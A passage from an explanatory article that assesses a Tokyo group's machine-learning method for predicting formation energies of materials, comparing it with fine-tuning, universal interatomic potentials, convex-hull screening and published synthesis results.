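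The study also measured how much fine-tuning damaged the features. After pretraining, atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds formed distinct clusters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised an index of cluster overlap to 6.2 times its original value, while multi-task fine-tuning raised it to only 1.3 times. Ordinary fine-tuning also shifted the features of molecules with extreme values much more than those of familiar ones (a distance of 6.54 against 3.75).

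That last result doesn't fit the theory of Kumar and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mainly changes the features of familiar inputs and changes those of unfamiliar inputs less. Both studies found that fine-tuning can damage pretrained features, but it may not always do so in the same way.

### Freezing or careful fine-tuning?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that adjusting features and prediction together on a limited range of values ties the model to that range. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their whole network on data that left out the extreme values. If the Tokyo explanation were right in general, the network should have extrapolated badly, but it outperformed training from scratch by as much on extreme values as on familiar ones. This is good evidence that the problem comes from losing what the model learned in pretraining rather than from end-to-end training itself.

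Zhang and colleagues write that their method closes the generalisation gap, by which they mean the gap between its improvements in interpolation and extrapolation. The network still makes much larger errors when it extrapolates. For the energy gap between a molecule's filled and empty electron levels, multi-task fine-tuning had an RMSE of 0.0034 on familiar molecules and 0.0171 on extreme ones, in the benchmark's units.

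The case against freezing features is also weaker for crystals, because Zhang and colleagues tested frozen features only on molecules. For crystals, they used Omee and colleagues' datasets and splits. Multi-task fine-tuning had the lowest error of ten models in 13 of 18 tests and beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7.8% on average.

The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 16.0% for refractive index but only 3.1% for the formation energy of perovskites. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between formation energy and the energies used in pretraining. If they are right, the features hardly need to change for formation energy, so freezing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. That would explain why the Tokyo method loses no accuracy on familiar layered compounds, while frozen features did badly on familiar molecules.

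It also raises doubts about the 68%. With a modern pretrained network, ordinary fine-tuning came within a few per cent of the best method on perovskite formation energies. None of those tests was as extreme as the alloys, but a better network might have narrowed the gap there too.

Unlike the Tokyo method, multi-task fine-tuning requires the user to have the original kind of training data as well as the network's weights, and to train the whole network on both tasks. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the molecular data in the second task with data on inorganic crystals, the error on extreme molecules rose by 20.3% and was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. With catalysis data from OC20, it rose by 17.8%. Anyone who applied multi-task fine-tuning to the three Tokyo networks would therefore have to decide whether OC20 is similar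 enough to bulk crystals, and nobody has tested that combination.

The method needs few examples of the target property. With a sixteenth of the training data, it predicted extreme energy gaps as well as ordinary fine-tuning did with all of it.

### Universal interatomic potentials

If the property of interest is an energy, a chemist may not need to train anything. A universal interatomic potential predicts the total energy $E$ of almost any arrangement of atoms, along with the force on each atom:

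$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of atom $i$, and the force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. The program uses these forces to relax the structure step by step, without DFT. The user can then subtract the energies of the pure elements to get the formation energy.

Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard, ranks these models by how well they find stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds has a lower energy, according to DFT. This is a harder standard than a negative formation energy, because the energy differences between a crystal and its competitors are often only a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom. The table shows some of the models listed on 25 November 2026. F1 combines the share of a model's picks that are stable (precision) with the share of stable crystals it finds. A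 perfect score is 1.

| Model | Date | Materials used for training | F1 | Precision | MAE (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 6.6 million | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.017 |
| PET-OAM-XL | January 2026 | 6.6 million | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.019 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 6.6 million | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.018 |
| DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj | June 2026 | 146,000 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.029 |
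| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 146,000 | 0.669 | 0.577 | 0.057 |
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 62,800 | 0.569 | 0.441 | 0.075 |

The leading model comes from the same family as the network that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. Its scores imply that about 153 of every 1,000 test crystals are stable, and that the model would label about 154 as stable, 144 of them correctly.

Better design and more data both contributed to the progress. DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj has half the error of MACE-MP-0, although both were trained on the same 146,000 materials. Training on 6.6 million materials lowered the error further, to 0.017 eV/atom. Since early 2025, however, the scores for finding stable crystals have hardly changed. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reported in February that PET-OAM-XL had reached first place. By late November, the model was eighth in the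 overall ranking, but that ranking also counts predictions of heat transport and relaxed geometry, and on F1 the model trailed the leader by only 0.011.

A low average error can hide some large errors. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* lists an RMSE of 0.072 eV/atom for eqV2 M, a 2024 model with an MAE of only 0.020 eV/atom. Riebesell et al., who created the benchmark, also warn that common error measures don't match the measures that matter most for discovery. Many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable, where even a small error can misclassify them.

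These scores aren't evidence of strong extrapolation either. The test crystals aren't in the training data, but researchers made them by swapping elements in known crystals, so many have familiar kinds of structure. Universal potentials mostly avoid extrapolating because they train on so much data that few materials lie far outside it. One of their main training sets, OMat24, deliberately includes a wide variety of structures and compositions. The models still get less accurate on materials unlike their training data, as the rising errors for unstable alloys showed.

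For formation energies, using these potentials may be the easiest option, since the trained models are public and the user needs no DFT values for the target materials. Each relaxation can take hundreds of evaluations of a large network, while the Tokyo method needs a single pass through three smaller ones, but relaxation still takes far less computation than DFT. The potentials don't directly predict properties such as Fermi energy or band gap. For those, a researcher would have to fine-tune the network or fit a regressor to its features.

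### Assumptions, data and cost

| Approach | Main assumption | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo method | Pretrained features describe the new materials well enough for a simple regressor | Public network weights and, in the published tests, a few thousand target values | One pass through three networks per material |
| E2T | A new group differs from the known groups much as they differ from one another | Target values from many distinct groups | Long training, and a support set kept in memory |
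| Transduction | Similar changes to materials have similar effects | A few hundred target values or more | Training on pairs and searching for anchors |
| Quantum-chemical inputs | Calculated quantities have a nearly linear effect within each category | About 100 measurements or more | A quantum calculation per molecule |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | The old task protects knowledge that the new one needs | Target values and suitable pretraining data | Training a whole network on two tasks |
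| Universal potentials | The new material's atomic surroundings resemble some in a huge training set | No target values | Many network evaluations per relaxation |

The published numbers can't show which approach is best, because the studies used different materials, properties and definitions of extrapolation. Sugiura and Mizoguchi didn't test their method against any of these alternatives.

The later alloys would be a poor choice for a test that includes universal potentials. Most of the leading ones were trained on MPtrj, a collection of structures from a 2022 release of the Materials Project. MPtrj probably contains many of the alloys added by 2021, so these models may already have been trained on the test data.

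The layered compounds would be a fairer test. Most of them exist only in the dataset from Mizoguchi's laboratory, and their labelled hosts would provide existing groups for E2T to use. Transduction and multi-task fine-tuning could use the same training and test sets as the Tokyo method. The quantum-chemical approach would be the hardest to include, since its published inputs cover only organic molecules.

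## How far would it help in finding new materials?

In a search for new materials, a property predictor reduces the number of candidates that go on to slower and more expensive tests. A group looking for a new battery electrode might proceed like this:

1. Generate candidate structures, usually by taking known crystals and swapping some elements for chemically similar ones. This takes almost no computing time.
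2. Estimate each candidate's energy with a trained model and discard those that look unstable.
3. Relax the remaining structures with DFT, calculate their energies and compare them with competing compounds.
4. Calculate the properties a battery needs, such as the voltage and how easily lithium moves through the crystal.
5. Try to make the best few in the laboratory and measure them.

For a catalyst, the fourth step concerns surfaces and how strongly the reacting molecules attach to them. The published tests of the Tokyo method are relevant mainly to the second step.

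There is a lot of work to save at that point. According to Matbench Discovery, experimenters have tested roughly a hundred thousand combinations of elements and simulations have covered about ten million, but simple chemical rules allow more than ten billion compounds of four elements. DFT already uses up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer.

Even a mediocre model reduces the number of DFT calculations needed to find stable crystals. About 15% of the benchmark's test crystals are stable, so a group that chose crystals at random would need about 650 calculations to find 100 stable ones. CGCNN was correct for 43.6% of the crystals it labelled stable, so a group that tested only those would need about 230. With the best universal potential of late 2026, it would need about 107. However, CGCNN also labelled about 40% of the stable crystals unstable.

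A predictor doesn't shorten the later steps. Winn (2026) writes in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* that AI models can generate millions of designs in minutes, but this hasn't led to a big increase in new materials in products. One reason is that many of the designs are unstable. Winn describes CrysVCD, a tool from MIT that tackles this in the first step by checking that a design obeys certain rules about its atoms' electrons before generating the full structure. Nearly 70% of the resulting designs passed a demanding computed test of whether a crystal's vibrations would break up its structure. As such generators improve, they leave less for a filter to remove.

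### Energy above the convex hull

Formation energy compares a compound only with its pure elements, but the same atoms might have even less energy as a mixture of other compounds. Suppose two invented elements, A and B, form three compounds:

| Compound | Share of B atoms | Formation energy (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| A₂B | 1/3 | −0.40 |
| AB | 1/2 | −0.40 |
| AB₂ | 2/3 | −0.50 |

AB has a clearly negative formation energy, so it looks stable. However, it can decompose into the other two:

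$$3\,\text{AB} \rightarrow \text{A}_2\text{B} + \text{AB}_2$$

The six atoms have an energy of 6 × (−0.40) = −2.40 eV relative to the elements when they form AB, and 3 × (−0.40) + 3 × (−0.50) = −2.70 eV when they form A₂B and AB₂. The decomposition therefore releases 0.30 eV, or 0.05 eV per atom.

On a graph of formation energy against composition, straight lines between the most stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull. Halfway between A and B, the line from A₂B to AB₂ is at −0.45 eV/atom. The energy above the hull is the difference between this value and the compound's own formation energy:

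$$E_{\text{above hull}} = E_{\text{form}} - E_{\text{hull}} = -0.40 - (-0.45) = 0.05\ \text{eV/atom}$$

A compound on the hull does not tend to decompose, at least at absolute zero. Compounds slightly above it can still last, as diamond does. In *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability* (2016), Sun, Dacek and colleagues found that about half of the known inorganic crystals they studied lie above the hull. Half of these are within about 0.015 eV/atom of it, and 90% are within about 0.067 eV/atom. Researchers therefore often keep candidates up to 0.05 or 0.1 eV/atom above the hull.

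The hull also changes as researchers find new compounds. About 33,000 of the Matbench Discovery test crystals are on or below the hull of previously known materials, but only around 20,000 remain stable once the hull includes the test crystals too.

### Which decisions do the errors permit?

In a typical screen, the hull comes from DFT values in a database and only the candidate's energy comes from the model, so the whole prediction error carries over to the energy above the hull. The Tokyo method's typical error for unseen hosts is 0.099 eV/atom. If a model predicted AB's formation energy too low by that amount, AB would appear to be 0.049 eV/atom below the hull and therefore stable.

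DFT's error is about as large, but much of it is systematic. If it made all three compounds look 0.1 eV/atom too stable, AB would still be 0.05 eV/atom above the hull. A trained model's errors vary more from one compound to the next, so they cancel less. Matbench Discovery cites earlier work in which models that used only chemical formulas predicted formation energies fairly well but did much worse on decomposition energies.

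The next table gives estimates of how the Tokyo method's errors would affect a screen. The estimates assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the RMSE, and that the chemist sets the cutoff to keep 95% of the compounds exactly on the hull.

| Test behind the RMSE | RMSE (eV/atom) | Cutoff above the hull (eV/atom) | Compounds 0.1 above the hull that pass | Compounds 0.5 above the hull that pass |
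|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered compounds, random split | 0.055 | 0.09 | 43% | 0% |
| Layered compounds, unseen hosts | 0.099 | 0.16 | 74% | under 0.1% |
| Later alloys, within the training range | 0.151 | 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| Layered compounds, extreme energies | 0.205 | 0.34 | 88% | 21% |

With errors of 0.1 to 0.2 eV/atom, the method can reject most hopeless candidates but can't choose among the promising ones. The 0.881 eV/atom error behind the headline figure applies only to alloys with formation energies above 1.575 eV/atom, none of which can be stable, so it matters less than it seems to. Even at that limit, a prediction would have to be too low by 1.8 times the typical error before the formation energy appeared negative.

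A screen at this accuracy couldn't determine whether LiC₆, one of the most important battery materials, forms at all. Judging by its voltage, LiC₆ has only about 0.014 eV/atom less energy than separate graphite and lithium. The screen also couldn't be expected to explain why sodium, as Kawaguchi and colleagues note, is the only alkali metal that doesn't enter graphite in the same way.

How many candidates a coarse filter removes depends on their energies. Energies above the hull in the Matbench Discovery test set have a standard deviation of 0.184 eV/atom, so an error of 0.205 would be larger than the spread among the candidates. But CGCNN had an RMSE of 0.233 on this set and still nearly tripled the share of stable crystals among those it selected. RMSE can therefore make a model look worse than it is for screening, as well as better. Counting correct and incorrect decisions would show directly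 how well the model screens, but Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't do this.

### Structures that DFT has already relaxed

A model that needs relaxed structures as input doesn't reduce the DFT work needed to find formation energies, because the DFT relaxation already gives the energy. Matbench Discovery therefore gives models only unrelaxed structures.

The Tokyo networks probably received relaxed structures, because both source databases provide them, but the preprint doesn't confirm this. If they did, errors in a real search could be larger than the published ones.

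Relaxation can change a crystal's structure a lot. The carbon sheets are 3.67 ångströms apart in LiC₆ and 5.94 ångströms apart in CsC₈, a graphite compound with caesium. A candidate made by replacing the lithium in LiC₆ with caesium will start with its sheets much too close together, and feature vectors based on those distances will describe a badly squeezed crystal.

Gibson, Hire and Hennig (2022), in *Data-Augmentation for Graph Neural Network Learning of the Relaxed Energies*, studied this problem with CGCNN. They cite an earlier test on 311 stable compounds, in which the network's mean absolute error was 0.056 eV/atom with relaxed structures and 0.370 eV/atom with unrelaxed ones. A screen based on the predictions from unrelaxed structures identified only 48% of the compounds as stable.

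Their own test used 623 unrelaxed compounds of niobium, strontium and hydrogen from a computer search for new crystals. A CGCNN trained on about 126,000 relaxed structures from the Materials Project, a fifth of them held back for validation, had an error of 0.251 eV/atom. As training went on, its predictions improved for the relaxed versions of these compounds but got worse for the unrelaxed versions. Someone who monitored only the error on relaxed structures would have kept training and made the model less useful.

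For every relaxed structure in the training data, the researchers added a copy whose atoms were randomly displaced by distances typical of real relaxations. They gave each copy the relaxed structure's energy, so the network learned to predict the energy a crystal would have after relaxing. This reduced the error to 0.086 eV/atom without new DFT calculations.

Retraining had an even clearer effect on screening. Only ten of the 623 structures were stable. To keep all ten, the original network needed a cutoff of 0.576 eV/atom above the hull, which also let through 491 unstable structures. The retrained network needed a cutoff of 0.039 eV/atom, which let through 130 unstable structures. A chemist would have had to run DFT on 140 structures instead of 501.

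Later results are less encouraging. Matbench Discovery includes CGCNN with and without this kind of training, tested on about 215,000 unrelaxed crystals:

| Measure | CGCNN | CGCNN with displaced copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (eV/atom) | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| Stable crystals found | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Picks that are stable | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| F1 | 0.507 | 0.500 |

The network's prediction error fell, but overall it was no better at picking stable crystals. More of its predictions lay close to the hull, where a small error can make a stable crystal look unstable, or the reverse.

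Universal potentials avoid the problem because they can relax the candidates. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes this relaxation as part of the benchmark task, which covers about 257,000 candidate structures. *An Efficient High-Degree, High-Order Equivariant Graph Neural Network* (2026) is part of newer work on predicting relaxed structures directly. A chemist could also relax candidates with a universal potential, then use the Tokyo method for properties that the potential doesn't predict, such as Fermi energy.

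The Tokyo features might work better on unrelaxed inputs than CGCNN did in these studies, because all three OC20 tasks include unrelaxed arrangements. Sugiura and Mizoguchi cite Gibson and colleagues as evidence that models fail outside their training data, but they report no test with unrelaxed structures. Mizoguchi's laboratory generated the starting structures of the layered compounds, so it could repeat the tests with those structures as inputs and the existing DFT energies as targets.

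### Missed candidates, batteries and catalysts

The preprint's claim that the method misses fewer candidates is hard to assess without energies above the hull. Testing it would require setting a cutoff, then counting how many stable materials each model rejects. This would be easy for the alloys, because the Materials Project also lists their energies above the hull. It would take more work for the layered compounds. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculated those with a version of DFT that includes the weak forces between sheets, so the competing compounds would need new calculations with the same version.

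Sugiura and Mizoguchi also call the method "immediately deployable" and write that it enables confident prediction of battery materials and catalysts with unprecedented stability or performance. "Immediately deployable" is fair for the software, but the claim about batteries and catalysts goes well beyond their tests, which don't cover voltages, lithium movement or surface reactions. Europa Press and Wanjek mention only possible applications.

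A more realistic use might be choosing guests for a known host. A negative intercalation energy doesn't prove that a guest will enter, because the empty host often doesn't exist as a real material. But every host in the dataset occurs in at least one compound that chemists have made. Kawaguchi and colleagues suggest that compounds with a lower intercalation energy than the known one might be accessible through ion exchange, in which one guest replaces another while the host stays intact.

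The Tokyo method could help rank such guests. When two compounds have the same host and the same proportions, the host's contribution cancels out of the comparison:

$$E_{\text{int}}^{(1)} - E_{\text{int}}^{(2)} = N\left(E_{\text{form}}^{(1)} - E_{\text{form}}^{(2)}\right)$$

Any error the model makes about the host therefore cancels too, but the remaining error per atom is multiplied by $N$, the number of atoms in the formula. The ranking would still be only a first guide, because ion exchange also depends on the salts that supply the new ions and take up the old ones.

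### Predictions that led to synthesis

Sugiura and Mizoguchi didn't use their method to propose a new material, and nobody made one as part of the study. Two projects published in 2025 provide examples of that kind of evidence that a method can help find new materials.

In *Structural constraint integration in a generative model for the discovery of quantum materials*, Okabe, Cheng and colleagues generated more than 10 million candidates with atomic patterns that can produce unusual magnetism. About a million passed a stability screen. The researchers simulated 26,000 of these in detail and found magnetism in 41%. They then made two new compounds, TiPdBi and TiPbSb, whose measured properties largely agreed with the predictions. They tried to make only a tiny selection of the candidates, so two compounds out of 10 million isn't a success rate.

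In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues at Microsoft used their model, MatterGen, to propose materials with a chosen stiffness. Their partners made one of these, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target, so the prediction of stiffness was a success. However, the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed randomly over the same positions, not arranged in the predicted pattern. Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out later that year that this disordered compound wasn't new, since chemists had reported it in 1972 and it was in MatterGen's training data.

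This kind of mistake is a general risk because DFT screens usually use small repeating blocks, which force the atoms into a regular order that heat may destroy in the real material. The same kind of mistake also affected the best-known success rate in the field. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or 71%. In a 2024 critique, Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues concluded that none of them was new, in many cases because the product was probably a known disordered compound.

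A trial of the Tokyo method could be much smaller. Chemists could use ion exchange to try to make twenty unreported guest and host pairs, ten ranked highly by the method and ten chosen by specialists without it, and publish the failures as well as the successes. Comparing how many pairs worked in each group would give a first estimate of how much the predictions help in the laboratory.
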